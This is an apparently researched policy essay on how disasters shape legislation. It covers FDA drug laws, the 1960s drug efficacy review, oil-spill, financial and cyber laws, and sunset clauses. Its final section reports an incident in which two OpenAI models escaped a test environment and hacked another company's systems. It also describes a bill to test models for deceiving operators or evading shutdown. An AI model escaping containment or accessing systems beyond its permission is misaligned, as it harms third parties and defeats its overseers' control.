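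The industry lost on lawsuits. The Senate's bill had contained language to help companies argue that FDA approval of a label protected them from patients' claims, but the final Act instead included a clause meant to keep such claims possible. Enzi disliked the clause but, like nearly everyone else, voted for the package. That broad support suggests that the deadline pushed both sides to compromise. Companies and their allies gave up protection from lawsuits, and the industry's critics gave up restrictions on advertising. The evidence for a deliberate trade is circumstantial, though, because companies might have accepted such a diluted law even without the fees at stake.

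### Vioxx, the report or the deadline?

The Congressional Research Service calls the expiring fees the "primary impetus" for the Act. Their deadline explains the Act's timing better than Vioxx does. After the withdrawal, Congress had two years of hearings, alarming estimates and bills from senior members of both parties, but it passed none of the bills. In the autumn of 2007, it finished a long and disputed bill in two days. Public alarm had persisted, and new fears about the diabetes drug Avandia added to it that year, but only the fees had a deadline.

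The deadline for renewing the fees does little to explain why the 2007 law let the FDA order new warnings, studies and safety plans. Congress renewed the fees under the same kind of pressure in 1997 and 2002, but gave the FDA only limited permission to spend some of the money on monitoring approved drugs. In 2002 it restricted this to a drug's first three years on sale. The most obvious difference in 2007 was that Vioxx had made the FDA's weak oversight of approved drugs a national issue. Reports in 2004 that some antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts in children had the same effect, so Vioxx was only part of the reason.

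The report probably had the least effect on the legislation's text, since Enzi and Kennedy had published their plan for the FDA's new powers before it appeared. It gave them independent support, and it may have helped get the database system into the law, because their own bill didn't include one. The report also affected when Congress acted. Democrats had asked Enzi to postpone the committee's work on S. 3807 until they had read the report, according to FDAnews' *Enzi May Hold Hearings Before Markup of Drug Safety Bill*. That left too little time to pass the bill in 2006, and the next Congress took it up in the year the fees expired.

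## What happens to a drug law passed in a crisis once attention fades?

In 2026 the FDA was still applying the 1962 efficacy requirement to a few medicines that were already on sale when it became law. After Congress passes a drug law, an agency has to write detailed rules, find people to apply them and defend its decisions in court, which can take years. By then newspapers and most legislators have stopped paying attention, but the companies have not. Lloyd Cutler, who bargained over the 1962 bill for the drug manufacturers, was one of the lawyers on their brief when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the law in 1973.

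### Which reforms last?

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows six American reforms after their passage. Elaine Kamarck, who ran President Clinton's programme for streamlining government, describes how they fared in her review, *Reinventing Reform*. Congress removed many special tax breaks in 1986 but had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005. It reformed farm subsidies in 1996, but substantial subsidies were back by 2002. An expansion of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, was short-lived because wealthier pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had. A reform of government purchasing partly lasted. Airline deregulation and a trading system for the emissions that cause acid rain survived largely intact.

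Patashnik told Matt Grossmann in a podcast interview that laws tend to last if they give organised groups a stake in keeping them, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide or weaken their opponents. He thinks interest groups matter more than public opinion at the time of passage, because they keep reading the details. He cites work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that government programmes are most vulnerable in their first ten years. He also mentions Leah Stokes's research on how opponents often weaken environmental laws after enactment through lobbying and the courts.

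This theory is better at explaining why a law lasted than at predicting whether one will, since a law that has lasted has nearly always gained supporters along the way. Patashnik answers that some trouble can be seen in advance. A law is at risk if its benefits are thinly spread and it quickly imposes large losses on particular groups. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts rarely check for this because they usually ask only whether a proposal can pass.

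The efficacy requirement is still in force for new drugs, although by this test it should have been vulnerable. A patient gains a little when a useless medicine disappears and may never notice, while its maker loses a product. Patashnik's point about investment may help explain why the requirement has lasted, because a company that has paid for controlled trials has a reason to want its competitors to pay for them too.

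Applying the same requirement to older drugs took the FDA decades. The table shows a simple reason for the difference.

| Type of drug | If the FDA makes no decision | Effect of delay on the company |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, 1938 to 1962 | It goes on sale after the deadline | Helps the company |
| New drug since 1962 | It stays off the market | Costs the company sales |
| Drug already on sale in 1962 | It stays on the market | Protects the company's sales |

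### The FDA's workload after 1938

The FDA had a heavy workload even before 1962. According to the Supreme Court, it let 9,457 new-drug applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, slightly more than one a day. In 1937 it had only 239 inspectors and chemists to police the country's food and drugs, and the 1938 Act added cosmetics and medical devices to their work. The Court said a typical application filled about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high, and some filled 400.

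Congress kept adding to the FDA's duties. Lehnhard records that the FDA had to test every batch of insulin from 1941 and of penicillin from 1945, and that Congress extended the system to streptomycin in 1947 and several other antibiotics in 1949. Laws on pesticides, food additives and colourings followed between 1954 and 1960. The agency could not charge companies for reviewing new drugs until 1992, so more applications did not bring in more money to review them.

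Many companies also sold copies or close relatives of reviewed drugs without applying. The FDA had told some of them by letter that experts generally recognised their product as safe, while others sold theirs illegally. The Supreme Court cited an estimate that by 1969 there were five of these "me-too" drugs for every drug with an application in effect. About 4,000 of the reviewed drugs were still on sale, which implies roughly 20,000 me-toos. The 1962 law required the FDA to find out whether all these products worked.

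### Thirty panels and 16,500 claims

For almost four years the FDA made little progress. The law gave manufacturers until October 1964 to gather evidence that their existing drugs were effective. That year the agency ordered them to report on what they were selling and to support any claims that went beyond the approved label. The industry did not comply, according to Judge Bryant of the federal district court in Washington in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). The manufacturers' association challenged the order in a Delaware court, where the case was still pending in September 1970.

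James Goddard became FDA commissioner in 1966 and gave the scientific work to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The Academy's account, *The Drug Efficacy Study*, describes how 180 specialists sat on thirty panels covering the main categories of drugs. They used the company's case for its drug, further evidence they requested from the company, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim separately, so a pill sold for headaches, fever and arthritis, for example, needed three favourable judgements.

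After several extensions, the manufacturers had until July 1967 to send in their evidence. The FDA received 2,824 reports from the panels between that October and April 1969, on about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies. The National Research Council's final report, *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), covers products ranging from mouthwashes and multivitamins to drugs for heart failure and cancer. The Academy considered its findings applicable to more than 80% of the drugs then on the market, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising*.

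According to the Supreme Court's later summary, the panels judged about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed.

These figures make the old drugs look worse than they were, because a drug could fail on three claims and still be valuable for a fourth. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces the FDA's answers to a House committee. The agency said that by 1984 it had found about 2,225 of roughly 3,400 drugs effective for at least one use. The other third had not been shown to work for any use, although some were still awaiting a decision. These shares are approximate because the sources give totals between 3,400 and 4,000 drugs.

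Pills that combined two drugs in a fixed ratio caused particular difficulty. Five of the panels examined products that paired an antibiotic with another antibiotic or with a sulfonamide, the drug family that includes sulfanilamide. In *FDA and Panalba*, Mintz (1969) asked whether the dispute over one of these products, Panalba, was a conflict between commercial and therapeutic goals.

### The lawsuit over delay

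The panels only advised the FDA, which had to evaluate each report before publishing it. The FDA graded each drug "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" or lacking substantial evidence. A company had twelve months to submit better evidence if its drug was probably effective, six months if it was possibly effective and 30 days if it lacked substantial evidence, and could keep selling the drug in the meantime. If no good evidence arrived, the FDA was supposed to begin withdrawing its approval, and the company then had 30 days to ask for a hearing.

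The American Public Health Association sued over the delay. Charles Edwards, by then the FDA commissioner, expected to publish every report by July 1971. But in February 1972 the FDA told the court that it had still not evaluated 814 of them. It had sent 327 of these back to the Academy for a second look, which took until October 1971. The FDA probably returned them because of confusion over the grade "effective, but", since the Academy's archive has a folder on clarifying that grade and many more on drugs re-evaluated in 1971.

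The FDA's lawyers argued that its published conclusions were not formal "findings", so it did not yet have to act on them. Bryant rejected this argument in August 1972. The law required the secretary to withdraw a drug that lacked substantial evidence, and manufacturers had known about the requirement for years. Bryant also ruled that the FDA had no good reason to withhold the remaining reports and that the court should set a deadline for the whole review.

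The case also shows that corporate resistance explains only part of the delay. The association said the FDA had left many drugs on the market even though their manufacturers had not requested a hearing within the 30 days allowed. The FDA did not dispute this, and nothing else prevented it from withdrawing those drugs. The association also wanted the FDA to use its emergency power against drugs that posed an imminent hazard, but Bryant found too little evidence that the agency had misused its discretion.

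### How the FDA avoided thousands of hearings

The FDA could not have held a full hearing on every drug that failed the review. In 1970 it issued a regulation that defined the "adequate and well-controlled investigations" required by the 1962 law. A company would get a hearing only if it could produce at least some evidence that met the definition.

The FDA took eight years to define in detail what Congress meant by an adequate and well-controlled study. Its regulation required a written plan stating the study's objective and how the researchers would select patients, make observations and reduce bias. The study had to compare the drug with a control by one of four recognised methods, and its report had to describe the statistical analysis. Researchers could use uncontrolled studies only as supporting evidence, and the FDA would disregard isolated case reports and "random experience".

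Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, the maker of Lutrexin, a drug sold for premature labour, miscarriage and period pain, took the FDA to court. When the company applied to sell Lutrexin under the 1938 Act, the FDA said the studies were not well enough controlled to justify the claims. But the agency let the application take effect because it could refuse a drug only on grounds of safety. For the Academy's review, Hynson submitted a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel was not persuaded. The FDA refused the company a hearing and withdrew approval of the drug.

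The Supreme Court decided the case in 1973 along with several others about the 1962 law. It upheld the regulation and the power to refuse pointless hearings, noting that Congress had distrusted doctors' impressions of a drug, "no matter how fervently held". The justices also ruled that the FDA could itself decide which products counted as new drugs, and could deal with a drug and all its me-toos in one proceeding, as long as each manufacturer had a chance to be heard. They wrote that "only paralysis would result" if the agency had to fight every product separately in court.

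The FDA had won the general power to refuse hearings, but a majority of the justices thought Hynson had submitted enough evidence on Lutrexin to deserve one, so the company got its hearing.

### What stayed on sale

A company that asked for a hearing could keep selling its drug until the FDA decided, and some hearings never took place. One of the longest disputes was over pills that combine oestrogen with a male hormone, which companies sold for menopausal symptoms that oestrogen alone did not relieve. The FDA offered hearings on such combinations in *Certain Drugs Containing Fluoxymesterone and Ethinyl Estradiol* (1976) and again in *Certain Estrogen-Androgen Combination Drugs* (2003).

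Two companies asked for a hearing in 2003, and one of them submitted data that June. According to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026), written by a former FDA official, the FDA wrote to the companies in 2011 to ask whether they still wanted to proceed. Abbott, which had bought one of them, withdrew its request. The other, Syntho, withdrew only in August 2025, after another letter. Meanwhile, the FDA would not accept applications for generic versions. The former official recalls how awkward it was to explain why only two firms could sell the pills. The unfinished review therefore protected the existing sellers from both competition and the efficacy requirement.

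On 27 May 2026 the FDA finally ruled that nobody had shown these pills to be effective. Its notice, *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026), was to take effect on 26 June. The agency postponed that date twice, to 24 September and then to 4 November, to consider issues that interested parties had raised, according to notices collected by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks regulations.

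FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five proceedings that are still open more than sixty years after the law passed. They concern two forms of Donnatal, which contains a barbiturate sedative; a slow-release nitroglycerin; Cetacaine, a numbing product; and amphetamines. About a dozen were open in 2016, when the FDA told the House committee that the open cases covered slightly fewer than 250 listed products, counting each strength and manufacturer separately. It had approved only about 50 of those products.

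These leftover drugs now make up a very small share of American medicine. The health department's inspector general reported in *Review of Less-Than-Effective Drugs in the Medicare Part D Program* that Medicare's drug plans recorded $43.3 million in costs for such drugs in 2006 and 2007, although the law barred the plans from covering any. That was less than 0.04 percent of the costs they recorded. Medicare's data system had rejected most of the records for these drugs but used an incomplete list, and the inspector general found that no definitive list existed.

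The delay probably did much more harm in the early years. When Bryant ruled in 1972, almost ten years after the law passed, patients could still buy drugs that panels of specialists had judged ineffective, and hundreds of the panels' reports were still unpublished.

### Did the delay correct any mistakes?

Slow enforcement can be useful when Congress has written a law in a hurry. The 1962 law gave existing drugs a transition period that Kefauver's original bill had lacked, but the FDA could still have done harm by enforcing it quickly and literally. About 2,225 old drugs worked for at least one use, while only 434 could support every claim. Separating the effective uses from the ineffective ones took time, and doctors might have lost some valuable medicines if the agency had removed every drug with a failing rating.

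First judgements could also be wrong. The FDA concluded in 1981 that skin treatments combining the antibiotic neomycin with a steroid lacked adequate evidence. The Pink Sheet reports that the agency later re-examined the old data, considered some new evidence and reclassified the products as effective. A faster process might have taken them off the market before anyone found the mistake. Bryant acknowledged a similar risk, that an overzealous regulator could ruin a manufacturer by destroying confidence in its products.

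This is a good argument for spending several years on the review, but a much weaker defence of the later delays. Congress had already allowed two years for companies to find evidence, and the FDA's grace periods added up to another twelve months. Syntho's request for a hearing stayed open for 22 years before the company gave up. The FDA also corrected its mistake about the skin treatments by re-examining data, which it could have done as well under a deadline.

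### What got the review moving

The outside panels made the first large difference. The FDA failed to collect the industry's evidence between 1962 and 1966, but the Academy's specialists judged nearly all the reviewed drugs within three years of starting. They also helped protect the agency from the charge that its own officials were deciding which medicines doctors could use.

The power to write rules mattered more once the panels had finished, because without the 1970 regulation, any company with a testimonial letter could have demanded a hearing. Courts upheld the regulation partly because it followed principles that scientists already accepted, so manufacturers could not easily call it arbitrary.

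Lawsuits both slowed the review and sped it up. The manufacturers' challenge to the 1964 order lasted for years. But the 1962 law, which gave the FDA 180 days to act on a new drug application, set no deadline for finishing the review of older drugs, and the public health association obtained one in court. The association also submitted a brief in the 1973 Supreme Court cases, opposing Cutler and the manufacturers. Few groups with no drugs to sell stay with a subject for so long.

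The same law had less effect on medicines sold without a prescription, which lacked these advantages. The Academy found only a quarter of the ones it examined effective. The FDA decided not to grade the Academy's 260 reports on them and announced a separate programme instead, which the public health association called "enormously elaborate". GAO's *FDA's Approach to Reviewing Over-the-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, but Progress Is Slow*, a report by Congress's auditors, puts the number of products at between 200,000 and 300,000. Consumers later sued over this review too. The U.S. Court of Appeals rejected their claims that the programme was unlawful and that the FDA was breaking the law by not enforcing the efficacy requirement in the meantime. But it set aside a lower court's ruling against them on their complaint about delay.

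A disaster can still produce results after attention fades if someone has set a goal with a deadline. Kamarck helped set up a commission on aviation safety after a TWA airliner crashed off Long Island in 1996. The commission recommended rules meant to cut airline deaths sharply within a decade, but the industry and the aviation regulator resisted. Kamarck had left government and wondered whether anything would come of it. Ten years later, she read a newspaper article that credited the commission with a significant improvement in safety. She is not a neutral judge, and one newspaper article cannot establish why flying became safer.

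### Follow-through on the 2007 Act

Much of the 2007 Act concerns drugs already on sale, so the incentives resemble those of the old efficacy review. A company can sell a drug while it finishes a safety study the FDA requires, and bad results could reduce sales. The FDA therefore has to track unfinished studies and press companies to complete them. Congress gave the FDA the power to fine companies that disobey, which the agency had lacked in the 1960s.

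HealthExec's *Government Accountability Office finds flaws in FDA's methods* reports that Congress's auditors found significant flaws in how the FDA tracked drugs after approval. They also found that about a quarter of the drug applications approved between October 2006 and December 2014 had used at least one programme for speeding up development or review, most often for cancer drugs. Drugs approved faster may have been studied for less time or in fewer patients, which makes monitoring after approval more important. The findings describe weaknesses without comparing them with the earlier system, so they do not show whether monitoring improved after 2007.

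The 2007 Act has a clear advantage over the 1962 law. Every five years, next in 2027, Congress must renew the FDA's authority to charge drug companies fees, which gives legislators a regular occasion to ask what became of the safety provisions. Drug companies also depend on the renewal, so the law has the kind of organised support that Patashnik thinks reforms need. But the companies mainly want the fees to speed up decisions on new drugs, and they have less reason to defend the money spent on monitoring drugs already on the market.

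The agency also needs enough staff to do the work. The National Academies' *Natural History of a Drug*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's report on drug safety, lists resources, legal powers and deadlines among the things that determine when the FDA acts. In August 2026 a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026), mainly about a shortage of menopause treatments, said that job cuts had significantly affected the FDA's drug centre. The centre both reviews new drugs and monitors those already on sale, but only the reviews have companies waiting for a decision.

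## What difference does it make to have a bill already drafted?

Congress already had a broad drug bill before it when the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths occurred in 1937, and again when the thalidomide story broke in 1962. There was no known bill on vaccine makers in the autumn of 1901, and senators wrote their drug safety bills of 2005 and 2006 only after Merck withdrew Vioxx. In the table, the months run from the first reports of deaths in 1901 and 1937, from *The Washington Post*'s article in 1962, and from the Vioxx withdrawal in 2004.

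| Law | Text waiting before the event | Text added after it | Waiting text lost | Event to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | No known bill, but foreign laws to copy | The whole Act | None to lose | 8 months |
| 1938 | S. 5, descended from the 1933 bill | Safety review of new drugs | FDA control of advertising | 8 months |
| 1962 | S. 1552 and the health department's H.R. 11581 | Definition of "substantial evidence"; patients' consent to experimental drugs | Limits on patents, dropped before the story broke | 3 months |
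| 2007 | No known safety bill, but a fee law due for renewal | Powers to order studies, warnings and safety plans | None to lose | 36 months |

The months to signature can't show whether having a draft helps. The vaccine law had no bill already drafted, yet it passed about as fast as the 1938 law. But it was less than two pages long and the large manufacturers supported it, whereas S. 5 was long, and its opponents had been fighting it and its predecessors for four years. The figure for 1962 depends on the starting point, and the law took more than ten months if counted from late 1961, when thalidomide came off the German market. In 2007 the fee deadline largely determined the date of signing.

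### Does a draft save time?

Writing a short law doesn't take long. Copeland had a bill on new drugs ready by the end of 1937, within about ten weeks of the first reports of deaths. The health department's 1962 amendments came even faster, but they drew on earlier drafts.

Preparation should save more time on a long, technical law. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* (Van Zwieten, 2023) describes a British reform to help struggling companies survive. In 2009 the government proposed a moratorium, a period in which creditors could not force a company to pay its debts. It later added a way to impose a rescue plan on creditors who had voted against the plan. Ministers consulted widely and committed to a version of the proposals in 2018, but they did not bring it to Parliament until the pandemic. On 28 March 2020 they promised a law, and they introduced the bill on 20 May.

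Van Zwieten finds that the resulting Act departed from the plan in harmful ways. The moratorium arguably can't achieve its purpose, and new rules to keep suppliers from abandoning a company in trouble impose unnecessary costs. Parliament also left the courts to decide the hardest question, which was when to approve a rescue plan against the wishes of a whole class of creditors. The government had a detailed policy in 2020, but it seems to have written much of the legal text in under two months. A finished bill might have avoided some of these faults, but not all of them, because some of the choices make sense only as responses to the pandemic.

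Congress moved even faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. 45 days later, President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The blogger gabsherm writes in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that surveillance proposals already waiting for political support became the "backbone" of the law. The post cites no sources, but the claim is plausible, because officials could hardly have written more than a hundred pages of law from scratch in six weeks.

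### Fourteen years of oil-spill bills

A draft saves less time when the obstacle is disagreement. Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina introduced an oil-spill bill, H.R. 1465, on 16 March 1989, according to the federal ocean agency NOAA. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground eight days later. Congress had been debating such bills for fourteen years, but it still took more than sixteen months to finish this one.

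The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House in November (Crow 1990, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*). The conference committee then made little progress. *Oil Slicks* (Ridgeway 1990) blames the shipping and oil industries for holding up the bill over two provisions, one of which required sturdier tankers. In June 1990, while the committee was still arguing, the supertanker *Mega Borg* caught fire and spilled oil off Texas. Crow thought this accident and another off New York might push Congress to act.

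After arguing about the bill for years, members of Congress passed it without a single vote against. The Senate vote was 99 to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > Senate > Vote 518*, and the House vote was 360 to 0. EPA's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990), a memo written that week, notes that Jones had used the last conference meeting to add a temporary ban on oil development off North Carolina, his own state. House members knew of concerns about how he had added it but were determined to pass the bill after such a long debate. Jones could use the bill to advance a local measure because almost everyone wanted to finish it.

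The unanimous votes came after the opponents had won concessions. Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* quotes *Congressional Quarterly* as saying that the industry "managed to limit its cost in significant ways", although the law could still cost it billions. For large tankers, the Act generally limited the owner's liability to $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever was greater. The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker would owe up to $120 million, whereas the first two years of cleaning up after the *Exxon Valdez* cost more than $2 billion.

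Over years of debate, a bill's supporters learn who will oppose it and what those opponents might accept. The opponents learn the same about the supporters, and may secure concessions before the public starts paying attention. Limited liability was probably part of a bargain that predated the spill. The official description of H.R. 1465 begins with "limitations on liability" and goes on to a fund for compensating victims. The drug industry's phrase "substantial evidence" remained in the bill after the thalidomide scandal in 1962, though not with the industry's definition.

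### Who steers the response?

People who write a bill in advance, hoping to decide what Congress does after a disaster, rarely get it passed without substantial changes. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) reaches this conclusion from a study of seven American financial laws from 1913 to 2020.

The creation of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is one of its examples. After a banking panic in 1907, Congress set up a commission under Senator Nelson Aldrich, who had earlier obstructed the food and drug bill. The commission published more than thirty volumes of research, and its members held 58 meetings with central bankers, financiers and others on a tour abroad. Aldrich then proposed a national association of banks under private control. In 1912 the Democrats and Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party both campaigned against the plan.

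Woodrow Wilson won the election, and his fellow Democrats drew on Aldrich's technical work. But Wilson put a government board in Washington over a network of largely private regional banks. Congress passed the law in December 1913. Aldrich's research had helped to settle how a central bank would work, but the election had more influence on who would control it.

In 1962, Kefauver also lost his main goal, limits on drug patents, but he kept the requirement that drugs be proven effective. Among the four drug laws, this is the clearest sign that a bill drafted in advance can shape the response to a disaster. The birth defects gave little reason to require proof of effectiveness, and Congress adopted the requirement because it was already in the bill.

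The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a less certain case. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to plan the country's cyber defences, published more than eighty recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, news broke that hackers had entered government networks through SolarWinds software. Gabsherm says that the act drew heavily on the commission's recommendations, but does not compare the texts.

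Other events also helped the law pass. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions the attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, and fears of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The president signed the law on 15 March 2022, fifteen months after the SolarWinds news and less than three weeks after the invasion began. Because three alarming events occurred in that time, it is hard to say how much the commission's early start contributed.

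The law's main requirements were still not in force in November 2026. Once they are, companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress gave the agency two years to propose a detailed rule and another eighteen months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

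CISA missed the final deadline in October 2025. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that a lapse in Department of Homeland Security funding delayed CISA's meetings with companies in the spring. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 10 November. Many comments on the proposal had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. The commission's work may have helped Congress agree that companies should report attacks, but it did not settle which companies and which attacks the rule should cover.

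### Ready bills that failed

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The spill was far larger than that of the *Exxon Valdez*. Congress again had a bill to work with, one on oil and gas leasing that Representative Nick Rahall had introduced in September 2009. After the spill, House Democrats added drilling safety rules to the bill and passed it on 30 July 2010 by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it.

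*How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, August 2010) compared the responses to the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon spills. In 1989 Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups all agreed that a law was necessary, but passing one still took about a year and a half. In 2010 the parties were much further apart. Senate Democrats wanted to remove the limit on oil companies' liability for damage from offshore drilling, and Republicans and some Democrats from oil states objected. The Obama administration had also broken up the agency that regulated offshore drilling, which it could do without Congress, and this may have made a new law seem less urgent.

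The shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut on 14 December 2012 killed twenty children and six adults. Proposals to require background checks for more gun buyers had been familiar for years. The Senate had passed one on sales at gun shows in 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, but it never became law. Four months after Sandy Hook, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, offered a compromise that covered gun shows and online sales. It won 54 votes but needed 60 to overcome the minority's opposition.

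Advocates of background checks had spent years refining their proposals, but gun owners' groups had organised against them over the same period. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and policy streams were ready in 2010 and in 2013, but the politics stream was not. More drafting could not have made up for the missing votes, since Manchin and Toomey had already narrowed their text to attract more senators and it still fell six votes short.

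These failures suggest that the successes did not depend on drafts alone. The Senate's leaders supported the 1902 vaccine bill, and by June 1962 the drug industry had accepted that some law would pass. A draft seems to matter most when enough legislators already want a law but have not agreed on its contents.

### Are laws passed in a crisis bad laws?

Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that proposals written beforehand can be part of the problem when Congress legislates in a hurry. In Romano's account, legislators facing a financial crisis feel they must act before anyone understands its causes. Advocates then offer them proposals designed for other problems, and Congress adopts these because they are available.

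Romano's best example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. It required public companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the report. Congress took this provision from a 1991 law on banks, and she says that nobody analysed whether it suited companies of every type and size. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest ones. She also mentions a rule on shareholders' rights to nominate directors. A court struck it down in 2011 because regulators had not properly analysed its costs and benefits, even though it had been in preparation for over a decade.

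*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* disputes part of this account, arguing that close elections and a bank merger have also led to major financial laws and that Congress usually reworks advocates' proposals. If so, Romano overstates the danger that Congress will pass old, unsuitable text, and advocates who draft bills in advance will have less influence than they hope.

Nahle (2026), who works for an animal welfare group, makes a similar charge against the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 in *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, calling them "knee-jerk legislation" that made drug development dependent on animal tests. The charge of haste is partly fair for the 1938 law, because Congress wrote its new-drug section only after the deaths. It doesn't fit the 1962 efficacy requirement well, because supporters had been promoting one for two years before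 the thalidomide story broke.

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law is that patients lost more from it than they gained. The number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 a year in the late 1960s. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the shortfall to it. He then estimated what patients lost by not having those drugs and what they saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the losses were much larger, and that the law's net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on prescription drugs.

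Critics of this conclusion point out that the decline began before 1962, so something else must explain part of it. Other economists therefore compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was less strict. They found that the number of new drugs produced for a given amount of research spending fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. That supports Peltzman's claim that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but suggests he attributed too much of the decline to it. A count of new drugs also gives the same weight to a major advance as to a slight variation on an existing pill.

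The benefit is harder to measure. Peltzman inferred a drug's value from what doctors prescribed and patients bought, and saw little sign that doctors had been wasting much money on useless new drugs before 1962. His method assumes that doctors eventually notice when a drug doesn't work. After 1962, National Academy of Sciences panels found most claims for older drugs unsupported, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. But a claim without good evidence may still be true, so the panels' findings don't show how much money patients had wasted.

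*Peltzman Revisited* returns to the question with newer data and finds that the faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is good evidence that delay can do great harm, but weaker evidence against the efficacy requirement, because vaccine makers still had to run large controlled trials.

In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 law did more harm than thalidomide itself. They say it would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the birth defects but led to six decades of lost lives because companies developed fewer useful drugs. The first claim is largely right about the efficacy requirement, but not about the law's new controls on experimental drugs. The number of lives lost is much less certain, because it depends on the value of drugs that nobody developed. In any case, the harm done by the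 efficacy requirement is an argument against a prepared proposal more than against a hasty one.

### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date. Congress would have to vote again after five or six years, when it would know more about what caused the crisis and how the law was working. To keep the second vote from becoming a formality, the law would set out in advance how to judge its success. Independent experts would then recommend keeping, changing or repealing it, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation by a fixed date.

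Expiry dates have a long history. In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws requiring regular reviews of their agencies. Romano reports that the reviews generally improved how agencies worked but did not abolish any major ones, though the evidence is limited and mostly qualitative. Congress also put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, with support from both parties. Romano and Levin (2021) argue in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* that the case for expiry dates is strong in finance because markets change quickly while crisis laws tend to stay as they are.

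Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that ordinary investors are too scattered to compete with the financial industry in normal times, but a crisis briefly lets political entrepreneurs organise them and pass a law. Once attention fades, the industry regains its influence and weakens the law, and officials enforce it less firmly. Coffee believes the flaws in such laws usually disappear quickly anyway, so an expiry date would mainly give the industry another chance to defeat the laws.

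Romano answers that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers are well organised even in normal times, and that businesses often disagree with one another. A vote in Congress also attracts more scrutiny than the private lobbying of an agency. Her argument about how quickly flaws disappear is stronger than Coffee's, since his own example of a quick correction, the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal controls, took eight years and an act of Congress. But her point about organised investors is harder to apply to medicines, because few groups represent the patients who might take a useless drug.

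The effect of an expiry date also depends on who loses if the law lapses. Drug companies wanted Congress to renew the FDA's fees in 2007, so the deadline made them more willing to accept new safety rules. If the efficacy requirement had carried a deadline, companies with weak evidence could have gained by waiting for the deadline to pass.

Five years may also be too short to judge a law. A five-year limit on the 1962 law would have expired in October 1967, the month the Academy's panels began delivering their reports on older drugs. The same limit on the cyber reporting law would expire in March 2027, when companies might have only a few months' experience of its main requirements, or none.

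## Have AI incidents already opened a policy window for testing laws?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's systems. Two days later six members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models undergo outside assessments. Stricter bills followed. The incident and others like it have helped to put AI testing on the agenda, but by early December Congress had not passed any of these bills.

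### What the bills in Congress would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, almost ten months before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill covers AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

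The department would test for behaviour such as deceiving operators or evading shutdown, then send the developer a report. But the bill requires developers only to take part, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in the tests. Even the 1938 drug law let the government refuse a product after seeing the evidence. Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight.

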